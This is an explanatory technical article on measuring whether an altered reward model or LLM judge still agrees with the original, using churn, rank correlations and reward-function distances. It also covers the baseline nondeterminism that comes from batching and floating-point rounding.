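# Whether a reward model's judgements survive quantization, distillation and further fine-tuning

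## Reward models, their verdicts and three ways of altering them

A reward model is a language model that developers have retrained to read a prompt and an answer and return a single number, higher for answers that people would like better. Companies and researchers use reward models to grade far more answers than people could. Teams usually test a reward model before relying on it, most often on a public benchmark. But they often deploy an altered version, which may be a copy whose numbers take up less memory, a smaller model that imitates the original, or the original after another round of training on fresh preferences. The test results describe the original model and may not hold for the altered version.

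Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, raise this question about compressed reward models, which are usually checked by confirming that their benchmark scores have barely changed. *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (2026) raises it for language models in general. Answering the question requires some knowledge of what a reward model computes and how each kind of alteration affects that computation.

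### From language model to score

A language model consists of a large set of numbers, its weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with a text. The text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, many layers of multiplication and addition produce a long list of numbers called the hidden state. A last layer converts this list into one number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely that token is to come next. Training adjusts the weights, and any later change to them can change the output. The reward models that Shewale and colleagues tested have between 0.6 and 8 billion weights.

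Developers build a reward model by copying a language model (the base model) and replacing its last layer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the usual design, in which the new layer computes the score as a weighted sum of the values in the hidden state at the answer's final token. The new layer is tiny, so nearly all the weights of a newly built reward model are still those of the base model.

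The training data are pairs. Annotators see a prompt with two answers and pick the better one; these days the annotator may itself be a language model. Nobody tells the model that an answer deserves a 3 or a 7, so training needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The standard rule comes from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It assumes that every item has a hidden strength and that people's choices reflect those strengths with some noise. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two answers, then

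P(a preferred to b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)),

where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^r(a) gives the second form.

Suppose a reward model scores answer a at 3.1 and answer b at 2.4. The margin, a's score minus b's, is 0.7. It is positive, so the verdict is for a. The sigmoid of 0.7 is about 0.67, so the model predicts that an annotator would pick a roughly two times in three.

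Training uses the same quantity. The loss on a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. If the annotator picked a, the loss here is about 0.40, and the training step widens the margin a little. If the annotator picked b, the loss is about 1.10, and the step pushes the margin down twice as strongly. Developers repeat this for every pair, commonly in a single pass over the set, because further passes risk overfitting.

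The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes no probability and no verdict. A raw score of 3.1 therefore means nothing by itself, and comparing the raw scores of two reward models is mostly pointless. The verdict depends only on the sign of the margin, so doubling every score in the example raises the probability from 0.67 to about 0.80 but leaves the verdict unchanged.

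So an altered copy can give quite different scores and still agree with the original. If it scores the two answers 2.6 and 1.9, both scores have dropped by half a point but the margin is still 0.7. If it scores them 2.7 and 2.8, each score has moved by only 0.4, but the margin is now −0.1 and the verdict changes to b. A verdict that differs between two versions of a model is called a flip. A model's judgements are all of its verdicts together, which amount to its way of ranking answers.

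### Judges that write a verdict

Some evaluators have no scoring layer. A generative judge is an ordinary language model that receives a prompt, two answers and instructions for comparing them, and replies in text. Lambert reprints a much-copied set of instructions from the chatbot test MT-Bench: the judge should compare the answers impartially, explain itself briefly, then print one letter for the first assistant, another for the second and a third for a tie. ("Evaluator" covers reward models and generative judges alike.)

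A judge's verdict is only a letter, but we can compute a margin from its logits. Just before printing its verdict, the judge has a logit for every token it could print next, including "A" and "B". The "A" logit minus the "B" logit is the equivalent of the difference between two scores from a reward model. This only makes sense if the judge was about to print one of those letters. Shewale and colleagues checked three judges on 200 prompts each and found that "A" or "B" was the top token in at least 98% of cases.

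Judges tend to favour an answer because of its position. Suppose the "A" logit exceeds the "B" logit by 1.0 when answer a comes first. The answers are then swapped, so that "B" stands for a, and "A" still leads by 0.2. The judge has picked the first answer both times. It assigned a probability of 0.73 to a when a came first, and 0.55 to b when b came first. For a consistent judge the two probabilities would add up to 1, and *Who can we trust?* (2026), a study of panels of such judges, treats their failure to do so as a form of logical inconsistency.

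The common remedy is to ask in both orders and average the results. Shewale and colleagues average the logit differences, which here gives a margin of (1.0 − 0.2) / 2 = 0.4 in favour of a. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, convert each pair of logits into a probability and then average the probabilities, which gives about 0.59 for a. Over two orders the methods must agree on the winner, because the average of two sigmoids is above one half exactly when their inputs sum to more than zero. The verdict can still look more decisive under one method than the other.

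A reward model scores each answer separately, so the order of the answers doesn't affect its verdicts. Its verdicts are also transitive, meaning that if a outscores b and b outscores c, then a outscores c. The verdicts of a judge that compares answers two at a time are not guaranteed to be transitive.

Lambert describes reading the two logits directly as a practice from earlier models, and says that a judge now more commonly writes out its reasoning before choosing. The logits at the verdict then depend on that reasoning, so an alteration to the judge can also change the verdict by changing the reasoning.

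### What the scores are for

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling. A language model generates N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. The language model's weights don't change. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat services, which use extra computation on each query, often rely on related techniques. Because best-of-N returns only the top answer, an alteration to the reward model that merely swaps the fifth- and sixth-ranked answers doesn't affect what the user sees.

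Reinforcement learning uses the reward model's scores to train another language model, called the policy. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. An optimizer then adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. This may repeat for thousands of batches or more. Here the size of a score matters as well as its rank, and an error in the reward model can affect the policy's weights even after the reward model is no longer used.

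In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) studied both uses. They had 113 reward models choose among 16 candidate answers per prompt, and they trained policies with 17 of those models. Shewale and colleagues mention that evaluators also filter training data and stand in for human raters.

Research on altered reward models most often tests them on the first RewardBench. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) builds this test from trios of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. Where possible, the chosen answer is better for a checkable reason, such as a bug or a factual error in the rejected one. The reward model scores the two answers separately and is correct if it scores the chosen one higher. Accuracy is the share of trios it gets right, and guessing would earn 50%.

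The core of the benchmark has 2,985 pairs in four sections:

- Chat (358 pairs) sets good conversational answers against clearly weaker ones.
- Chat Hard (456) has trick questions and subtly wrong responses, many of them written to fool automated judges.
- Safety (740) checks for a preference for refusing dangerous requests, and for answering harmless ones that merely contain alarming words.
- Reasoning (1,431) consists of mathematics and code, with correct solutions against faulty ones.

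The official score also gives some weight to older preference datasets, but Shewale and colleagues use only the 2,985 pairs. RewardBench 2 is harder. Most of its sections compare one good answer with three bad ones, which lowers the expected score from guessing to 25%.

Accuracy of this kind measures how many verdicts are correct, but not which ones. Malik and colleagues call a good benchmark score necessary but not sufficient for successful reinforcement learning, because the outcome also depends on how well the reward model matches the policy it is training.

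### Quantization, distillation and further fine-tuning

Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits. Developers normally use 16 bits per weight. A 4-bit copy replaces each weight with a nearby value from a list of 16, scaled to suit each group of neighbouring weights. This shrinks a reward model with 8 billion weights from about 16 gigabytes to a little over 4, and common software can do it with one setting when the model is loaded. The natural baseline for the copy is the 16-bit original, also called the full-precision version.

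Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers nearly always do this to cut costs. *SAGE* (2026), which describes a system for grading search results, reports that its large teacher judge costs 92 times as much to run as the 8-billion-weight student that does the daily grading. For *How2Everything* (2026), a project on step-by-step instructions, grading 7,000 examples with GPT-5 cost around $15, so the developers trained an 8-billion-weight judge on 73,000 of GPT-5's gradings. They then used that student both for evaluation and as the reward in reinforcement learning. The teacher and student can be different kinds of evaluator. *RM-Distiller* (2026), for example, uses generative models such as GPT-4o to teach a reward model with 3 billion weights.

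Further fine-tuning trains an existing reward model on new preference pairs. A team might do this because its refusal policy has changed, or because the answers it now needs to score differ from those in the original data. The architecture stays the same, and training adjusts the model's current weights to fit the new pairs.

The three methods produce models that relate to the original in very different ways. Quantization alters the original's existing weights to save memory, and any flipped verdict is an unintended side effect. Distillation trains a student with its own weights, often from a different base model, to copy a set of the teacher's outputs. Those outputs are the only link between the two models, so nothing in the procedure forces them to agree on answers unlike those in the set. Further fine-tuning changes verdicts on purpose. A fine-tuned copy with no flips would have learned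 no new preferences, so the concern is with flips on questions that the new data were not meant to affect.

Real systems combine these alterations. *RoboAlign-R1* (2026) trains a model that generates video of robots at work, using a teacher judge that takes about 2.8 seconds to grade one clip. A student trained to reproduce the teacher's scores takes about 20 milliseconds. As the video model improves, its clips become less like those the student was trained on, so at regular intervals the teacher grades a new batch and the student is trained again. The final reward model is a distilled copy that has been further fine-tuned several times.

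## What it takes for two reward models to agree

Two versions of a reward model can agree strictly or loosely. Suppose the original scores four answers to a prompt, a to d, at 4, 3, 2 and 1. Each copy in this table matches the original less closely than the one before.

| What the copy matches | Its scores for a, b, c, d | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 4, 3, 2, 1 | Nothing |
| Margins | 14, 13, 12, 11 | Every score |
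| Verdicts | 8, 6, 4, 2 | Every score and every margin |
| Top answer | 4, 1, 2, 3 | Three of the six verdicts |

If two reward models give the same scores, they also give the same margins between responses. The same margins guarantee the same verdicts on which response is better, and the same verdicts guarantee the same top answer. None of these guarantees works in reverse. Models with the same verdicts also have equal accuracy on a benchmark, but equal accuracy doesn't determine most of their individual verdicts.

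The number of flipped verdicts is a poor guide to whether best-of-N will return the same answer. The last copy in the table flips three verdicts and still ranks a first, while a copy with scores of 3.4, 3.5, 2 and 1 flips only one but ranks b first. Two reward models can also agree on the best option but disagree once that option is removed. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers A to B to C and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. The system behaves perfectly while A is available, but without A it pursues C, the outcome the user likes least.

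### Changes that leave every verdict intact

Adding a constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt changes no verdict, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt. A reward model that adds 5 to every answer about cooking and subtracts 2 from every answer about tax keeps the same margins, because a margin compares two answers to one prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that, for the same reason, training on preference pairs never determines these constants. The constants matter when somebody compares scores across prompts, for example by keeping all training examples that score above 2, or combines several reward models by taking the median score. Eisenstein and colleagues needed to combine reward models, so they added a term to the training loss that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

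Multiplying all scores by a positive number also preserves every verdict, but it changes the implied probabilities. If a copy doubles every score, a system that sends close calls to a human reviewer will send fewer.

More generally, applying any increasing function to the scores preserves the ranking of answers. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun and Shen (2024) use the term "order consistency" for the goal of ranking answers as the true reward would, whatever the scores themselves are. Order consistency is enough for best-of-N, which picks the answer with the highest score, but not for reinforcement learning, which uses average scores.

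Two reward models can agree on every pair of answers and still disagree about which policy has the higher mean score, and so which is better. For example, suppose that on the same prompt, policy A writes an answer that scores 0 half the time and one that scores 10 the other half, while policy B always writes an answer that scores 6. B is ahead, with a mean of 6 to A's 5. If a second reward model gives each answer the square of its original score, the answers keep their order, at 0, 36 and 100, but A is now ahead, with a mean of 50 to B's 36.

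A policy gives each possible answer some probability, so choosing between policies by their average reward is like choosing between lotteries. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, apply von Neumann and Morgenstern's result that the only changes to the scores that preserve every preference between lotteries are multiplying them all by the same positive number and adding a constant. The constant can vary by prompt if all the policies face the same prompts, but the multiplier must be the same for every prompt. Suppose one policy leads another by 1 point on coding prompts and trails by 2 on an equal number of chat prompts, so it loses overall. If an altered reward model triples the coding scores, the policy's lead there becomes 3 and it wins overall, again without any change in how the reward model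 ranks answers to the same prompt.

The same distinction affects what a policy learns. In the usual setup, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the ideal trained policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

(starting probability) × e^(score / γ),

where γ is the strength of the penalty. A constant for the prompt multiplies every answer's weight by the same factor and cancels out. Doubling the scores has the same effect as halving the penalty, so the policy moves further. An increasing function that bends the scale can do much more. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, consider two good answers, one preferred to a reference answer 99% of the time and the other 99.9%. With γ = 1, training on the raw scores multiplies the odds of the second answer against the first by about 10. After a transformation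 that flattens high scores but keeps their order, the factor is 1.01.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can still train a policy arbitrarily slowly if it gives nearly equal scores to the answers the policy tends to write. A much less accurate model that spreads those scores out can do better. So an alteration that shrank some score margins without reversing them would pass any test that checks only which answer the model prefers, but might still affect training.

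### Why accuracy cannot reveal churn

Most tests of altered models compare only accuracy, not individual verdicts. Suppose two versions of a reward model judge the same 100 pairs:

| | Copy right | Copy wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Original right** | 82 | 8 (harmful flips) |
| **Original wrong** | 8 (helpful flips) | 2 |

The original is right on 82 + 8 = 90 pairs, and so is the copy. Yet they disagree on 16. That share of flipped verdicts, here 16%, is called churn. A harmful flip turns a right verdict into a wrong one, and a helpful flip does the reverse, with the benchmark's labels deciding what counts as right. As shares of all pairs,

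change in accuracy = helpful flips − harmful flips,

churn = helpful flips + harmful flips.

*HiFA4* (2026), a paper on running language models with 4-bit arithmetic, uses the same subtraction to explain why it counts newly wrong answers separately. If a copy gets as many questions newly wrong as newly right, its accuracy doesn't change.

Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, formalize the observation as a theorem. If both versions have accuracy α, harmful and helpful flips must be equally common, each making up a share h of the pairs. Helpful flips can only come from pairs that the original got wrong, so h is at most 1 − α. Harmful flips can only come from pairs it got right, so h is also at most α. When α is at least one half, the limit on h is 1 − α, and churn, which is 2h, can be anything from 0 to 2(1 − α).

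Two versions that are both 90% accurate may therefore agree on every pair or disagree on as many as 20%, which happens when their errors never overlap. This maximum is 80% at 60% accuracy and 10% at 95%, so high accuracy gives some assurance of agreement, but only for pairs like those in the benchmark.

Churn is at least the difference between the two models' accuracies and, if both accuracies are above one half, at most the sum of their error rates. In Shewale and colleagues' most striking case, a reward model with one billion weights scored 88.41% before quantization and 88.38% after. Those scores are compatible with any churn between 0.03% and 23.2%. The measured churn was 4.0%, from 60 harmful flips and 59 helpful ones.

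A significance test on the accuracies doesn't show how often two versions of a reward model disagree. The standard choice, McNemar's test, uses only the pairs on which the versions disagree and tests whether flips from right to wrong are as common as flips from wrong to right. If the two kinds are equally common, the result is p = 1, no evidence of a difference in accuracy, whether there are two flips or two thousand.

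The two kinds of flip can balance even though a good model has far more right verdicts to lose than wrong ones to correct. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) traced the balance to confidence in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, which introduced the term "flips" for compressed language models. They measured the gap in probability between a model's first and second choices on multiple-choice questions. For Llama 2 with 70 billion weights, on a broad test of knowledge, the gap averaged 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Small disturbances overturn a narrow lead more easily, and a 4-bit copy changed 5.0% of the right answers but 13.2% of the wrong ones.

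When there are only two answers to choose from, flipping a wrong verdict always makes it right, so flips in opposite directions can cancel and leave accuracy unchanged. For a reward model that is 90% accurate, this requires wrong verdicts to flip at nine times the rate of right ones. In Shewale and colleagues' example, about 17% of wrong verdicts and 2.3% of right ones flipped. Flips don't have to balance, and an alteration that does more damage may well lower accuracy too, but steady accuracy is not evidence that few verdicts flipped.

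Dutta and colleagues distinguish capability metrics, such as accuracy, which measure how good a model is, from distance metrics, such as churn, which measure how much it differs from another model. This distinction applies to any altered model. Because a compressed copy is supposed to be a drop-in replacement, they argue for judging it by distance. Churn is also easy to measure, since it requires only the two versions' verdicts on the same pairs. Labels are necessary only for separating harmful flips from helpful ones.

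### A measurement across bit-widths

Rababah and colleagues tested their point on four language models, none of them a reward model, that answered multiple-choice questions at precisions from 8 bits down to 2. Their measure, correctness agreement, is the share of questions that both versions get right. Since each version's accuracy includes those questions once,

churn between right and wrong = original accuracy + copy's accuracy − 2 × correctness agreement.

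Their clearest example comes from Winogrande, a test with two options per question, which makes it directly comparable to pairwise verdicts. The model Vicuna-7B scored 52% both at full precision and at 6 bits, but the two versions were both right on only 29.4% of questions, which works out at 45% churn. Two independent guessers with 52% accuracy would disagree on about 50%, so the versions agreed only slightly more often than such guessers would.

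The models did better on ARC, a set of school science questions, with published full-precision accuracies of 80.8% for Mistral-7B and 74.1% for Llama-3.2-3B.

| Bits | Mistral accuracy | Mistral churn | Llama accuracy | Llama churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 71.0% | 16.2% | 62.8% | 22.3% |
| 6 | 71.0% | 15.4% | 62.1% | 22.4% |
| 4 (K-type) | 71.2% | 16.0% | 62.0% | 21.5% |
| 3 | 69.4% | 16.8% | 60.4% | 24.1% |
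| 2 | 68.2% | 18.4% | 54.2% | 27.9% |

Rababah and colleagues give a flip rate of 31.8% for Mistral at 6 bits. They subtract the correctness agreement, 68.2%, from 100%, which wrongly counts questions that both versions got wrong as flips. The answers to only 15.4% of questions changed between right and wrong. On questions with more than two options, a model can also swap one wrong answer for another. Dutta and colleagues leave those changes out of their flip counts and report that including them would raise the counts by 20–40%. This can't happen with pairwise verdicts, because each pair has only one wrong verdict.

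The first row is more puzzling. Nearly all the churn and a drop of about ten points in accuracy already appear at 8 bits, and going from 8 bits to 4 adds almost nothing. Rounding is an unlikely cause. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, ran two decision models at full precision and at 8 bits in the same software, and the same 8-bit format changed only 0.9% and 1.0% of 2,400 decisions. Switching software at full precision changed less than 0.7%. These are different models, but the gap is so wide that something else probably differed between Rababah and colleagues' full-precision and quantized runs, such as the prompt format or the way of scoring options. This doesn't affect the theorem, but it makes the measured churn weak evidence about quantization.

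Blagojevich and Sunderland's own data show the cancellation without that problem. Across 31,275 questions, a 4-bit version of the larger model got six fewer right than the original. It missed 436 that the original had answered correctly, but corrected 430 of the original's errors.

### Rank correlation

A rank correlation can summarise how far two versions of a reward model agree on the order of many answers to a prompt. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Kendall's tau is the share of answer pairs that the two versions order the same way minus the share they order differently. With no ties, tau is 1 − 2 × churn. Spearman's correlation depends on the square of each answer's change in rank, so one answer that falls ten places counts for more than ten answers that fall one place each.

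Neither Kendall's tau nor Spearman's correlation takes account of where in the ranking a disagreement falls. Ten answers form 45 pairs. If a copy swaps the first and second answers, tau is 1 − 2/45, or about 0.96, and Spearman's correlation is 0.99. Both values are the same if it swaps the ninth and tenth instead. But only the first swap changes the answer that best-of-10 returns.

Researchers in information retrieval faced this problem with search results, where users mostly look at the top of the list. *Weighting by Tying* (2023) and *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* (2014) describe several measures that give extra weight to the top. One, mentioned in the 2014 paper, gives each rank i in a list of n the value 1/i + 1/(i+1) + … + 1/n and correlates those values. For ten answers, first place is worth 2.93, second 1.93 and last 0.1. Swapping the top two now lowers the correlation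 to 0.86, while swapping the bottom two leaves it at 0.998. *Weighting by Tying* also describes schemes that let the user put the weight elsewhere in the ranking.

Researchers also have to choose how to combine prompts. Pooling all the scores before ranking them brings back the prompt-specific constants, so two versions with identical judgements could correlate poorly. Ranking the answers to each prompt separately avoids this. Eisenstein and colleagues ranked five answers per prompt this way to track how far reward models diverge while a policy trains. They also found that reward models with nearly equal accuracy chose different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time when their base models had been trained from different random starting points.

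An average over prompts can still hide a cluster of flips, say on medical questions, among thousands of stable verdicts elsewhere. The same number of flips can also have different effects. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that a wrong score has a negligible effect on reinforcement learning if the policy almost never writes the answer in question. Underrating a mediocre but common answer can even speed up training, because it keeps the policy from settling on that answer.

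### Distances between reward functions

Reinforcement learning researchers have built distances between reward functions that harmless changes don't affect but other changes do. In their setting, a reward function R(s, a, s′) gives a number for each step, in which an agent in state s takes action a and arrives in state s′. One harmless change is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step, where Φ is any function of the state and γ here is the discount applied to later rewards. Over a whole episode, the added terms cancel except for an amount fixed by the starting state, so they don't favour any policy over another.

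Gleave and colleagues' distance, EPIC, removes shaping first. It replaces each reward with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where the capital letters stand for randomly drawn states and actions, and E is the average over them. Two functions that differ only by shaping become identical. EPIC then computes the ordinary (Pearson) correlation ρ between the two results and reports √((1 − ρ)/2), which also removes any positive multiplier and constant shift. The distance runs from 0 for equivalent functions to 1 for opposites. Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits how much the best policy for one function can lose when judged by the other. The guarantee requires the sampled steps to cover the situations those policies reach.

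Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that also ignore a second harmless change: moving reward between the possible outcomes of one action while keeping its expected value. EPIC doesn't ignore this change, and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) notes that EPIC can place two functions that differ only in this way almost as far apart as opposites. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two functions rank all policies alike. It also gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss, so that loss is small if and only if the distance is small. In tests on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, a STARC distance correlated at 0.86 with the actual loss, compared with 0.78 for EPIC.

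Much of this is simpler for a reward model that scores complete answers. The prompt is the state, the answer is the action, and the episode ends there. Shaping only adds a constant to the scores for each prompt, and moving reward between outcomes is irrelevant because each action has only one. An EPIC-style distance then comes from subtracting each prompt's average score, correlating the two versions' remaining scores, and converting the correlation as above. For the answers worth 0, 6 and 10 in the squaring example, the correlation is 0.96 and the distance is 0.14. Both rank correlations are 1, so only the distance detects the kind of change that reversed the order of policies A and B.

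*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, recommends such distances when true rewards are available for comparison. They rarely are for human preferences, but a team checking an altered copy can use the original's scores instead. Choosing which answers to score is difficult, because nobody can average over every possible text and a distance computed on one policy's answers may not hold for another's.

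Applying the original formulas token by token is harder still. EPIC draws the next state independently of the current one, so for text, adding one word could lead to an entirely unrelated text. Gleave and colleagues defend scoring impossible steps because they may become possible in a new environment, but adding a word can't replace the preceding text in any environment. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that such steps lie outside a learned reward's training data, so its values there are unreliable. It proposes a distance, DARD, that accounts for how the environment moves from state to state. Even with DARD, scores for unfinished answers may mean little, because most reward models learn to score finished ones.

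STARC distances can be estimated from sampled real steps, but sampling adds noise. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of about 0.9 between two reward functions whose true distance was 0, and 1.7 between two opposite functions. The estimates ranked the two pairs correctly, but an error of that size would hide the difference between a reward model and a lightly altered copy.

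## How much verdicts vary between reruns and retrained copies

Running the same reward model again can flip a few of its verdicts, and retraining it with a different random seed can flip many more, even though neither is meant to change its judgements. The share of verdicts that flip in a quantized, distilled or fine-tuned copy needs to be compared with both baselines. If reruns flip no verdicts and a new seed flips 10%, a copy that flips 1% has changed more than a rerun would explain, but far less than a retrained model would.

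### Why identical weights can give different scores

Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Many reward models run in BF16, a 16-bit format in which the next number after 1 is 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is enough to round the total up to 1.0078. If 0.0016 and 1 are added first, the sum rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 leaves it there. In FP32, the 32-bit format, both orders give the same answer for these numbers.

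A reward model performs billions of additions per score. The graphics processor (GPU) splits long sums into parts and adds them in parallel, and how it splits them depends on the batch size, which is the number of texts it processes at once. *LLM-42* (2026) notes that on a busy server, the same request can share a batch with different requests each time, so the GPU may add its numbers in a different order.

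The AI company Thinking Machines Lab, in an article quoted by the blogger Willison (2025), attributes differences between reruns mainly to changes in server load, which change the batch size. It rejects the common explanation that the GPU's parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, because running a language model rarely involves operations that depend on which processor finishes first. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) likewise distinguishes true run-to-run randomness, which is uncommon, from dependence on the batch.

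In an experiment in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), a small language model made 32,640 next-token choices, processing one text at a time. An exact rerun changed none of them. Processing the texts in batches of 32 changed 62 choices (0.19%), and in all 62 cases the top two logits had been less than 0.05 apart.

*Same Text, Different Prediction* (Kasa, Kasa and Negi, 2026) studied text classifiers, many of which, like reward models, produce their output in a single pass. Exact reruns again gave identical results. In FP32, changing the batch size flipped no labels in 226,104 comparisons. In BF16, the same change moved one predicted probability by 56.7 percentage points, though labels changed mainly where the classifier was nearly undecided.

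Kasa and colleagues also prove that a label can't change if the gap between the top two logits is more than twice the largest change in any logit. Similarly, if rounding moves each of a reward model's scores by at most ε, it moves the margin between two answers by at most 2ε, so only pairs with margins of 2ε or less can flip. Outputting scores in BF16 adds more rounding. Between 4 and 8, BF16 scores come in steps of 1/32, so answers with close scores can tie.

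Padding can change more labels than rounding does. Texts in a batch must have equal length, so software fills out the shorter ones with dummy tokens. In older models that learn a separate code for each position, padding on the left changes the input by shifting every real word to a new position. Kasa and colleagues found that this changed about one in five labels in their GPT-2 classifiers, including confident ones. It changed none in Qwen3, which encodes the distances between words.

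Special GPU programs can keep the order of additions the same for every batch size. In Kasa and colleagues' tests, these programs removed the batch effect completely but took 1.3 to 1.5 times as long on large batches. Recomputing only the close calls under fixed conditions takes less compute. In a held-out test, this caught all 44 flips while recomputing 22% of predictions.

### The RewardBench reproducibility study

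*A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*, an Interconnects newsletter article, describes how RewardBench's maintainers investigated a user's report that one reward model's accuracy on a set of preference pairs rose from 42.9% to 48.0% when the batch size went from 1 to 3. The table shows three models' accuracy on 985 pairs after the maintainers corrected the handling of long texts and padding. Beaver was built to score harmfulness, so its low agreement with general preferences is unsurprising.

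| Reward model | Batch of 1 | Batch of 5 | Batch of 20 | Mean margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A strong, correctly implemented model | 76.4% | 77.1% | 77.6% | 2.6 |
| OpenAssistant, an older model | 59.0% | 59.9% | 60.0% | 0.8 |
| Beaver | 45.2% | 45.6% | 46.1% | −0.2 |

The number of pairs each model judged correctly changed by 9 to 11, so at least about 1% of verdicts changed. Interconnects predicted that models with wider margins would vary less, but the first two models varied equally. All three were more accurate in larger batches. Rounding should not favour correct answers, so some systematic effect, perhaps from padding, may remain.

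Much of the variation first reported came from faulty software. With the user's incorrect prompt template, Beaver scored 43.1% in batches of 1 and 47.7% in batches of 5. Correcting only the padding and text handling brought these to 46.6% and 46.7%. Another model, based on DeBERTa, produced scores from −2.74 to −1.98 for five copies of the same text in the same batch. The article concludes that an error of 1–3% is unavoidable in most accuracy results, but that figure includes errors from the software of the time as well as from the arithmetic.

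Verdicts probably vary less in a careful setup. Blagojevich and Sunderland's switch of software, described earlier, changed less than 0.7% of decisions at full precision. Shewale and colleagues used one type of GPU throughout, which rules out differences in hardware, but they don't report rerunning the full-precision models as a control. Their quantized reward models flipped between 1.1% and 12.3% of verdicts. The top of that range is far above what rounding differences between reruns are likely to cause, but the bottom is close enough to the rerun figures that a control would have been useful.

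### Judges that sample their verdicts

A generative judge that writes out its reasoning can turn a tiny rounding difference into a different verdict, because one changed word affects everything after it. Yuan and colleagues ran four language models under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. The models always chose the most likely next token, so there was no deliberate randomness. In one case, two runs diverged where "know" and "have" each had a probability of about 47%.

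The effect was largest for models that reason at length. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, one such model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.2 percentage points across the 12 settings in BF16, and zero in FP32. On MATH500, a larger set, the standard deviations were 1.0 and 0.1 points. These models were solving problems, but the same mechanism can affect a judge that reasons before giving its verdict. Yuan and colleagues suggest storing the weights in 16 bits and doing the arithmetic in 32.

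Most generative judges are also random by design, drawing each token according to its probability. A setting called temperature controls how often they pick less likely tokens, and at temperature 0 they always pick the most likely one.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, to compare the same pair of answers 50 times for each of 29 questions. At temperature 1, an average of 13.6% of trials went against the majority verdict for their question. Each judge had at least eight questions where all 50 verdicts agreed and eight where more than 20% went against the majority.

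The average measures how often a single trial differs from the majority verdict, while churn measures how often two single runs differ from each other. Either run may depart from the majority. If 20% of trials favour answer b and the rest favour a, two trials disagree with probability 2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 32%. Over all 29 questions, the average churn between two runs must lie between about 14% and 24%. Yagubyan takes the average difference from the majority to mean that about one verdict in seven would change on a rerun, which is at the low end of this range.

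These figures come from a hard test, because Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality. When the judges graded the answers separately, the averages were 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. The order of the answers also varied at random between trials, so the judges' position bias may have caused some of the flips. At temperature 0, the share of minority verdicts fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remainder to rounding and batching on OpenAI's servers, but position bias could explain part of that too.

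Taking a majority vote over repeated trials makes verdicts more stable. A single trial matched the 50-trial majority 86.6% of the time, and reaching 95% agreement took 11 trials on average. For the less stable half of the questions, even 15 trials reached only 90% agreement. Voting can't remove a consistent bias or the verdict's dependence on how the instructions are worded. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning altered the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

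Shewale and colleagues read a judge's margin directly from its "A" and "B" logits, which avoids sampling. Churn measured this way is not comparable with churn between two sampled verdicts.

A judge can also be stable without being good. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited scientific claims and checked whether seven judges changed their verdicts when they should. At matched settings, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9% of edits that altered the correct answer.

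### Judges that run on someone else's servers

Users of a hosted judge can't control the batch size, the hardware or the software. *DiFR* (2025) points out that different providers of the same model may use different GPUs and custom software. Some large models also send each token to a few specialised parts of the network, called experts, and the choice of experts can depend on other users' texts in the same batch.

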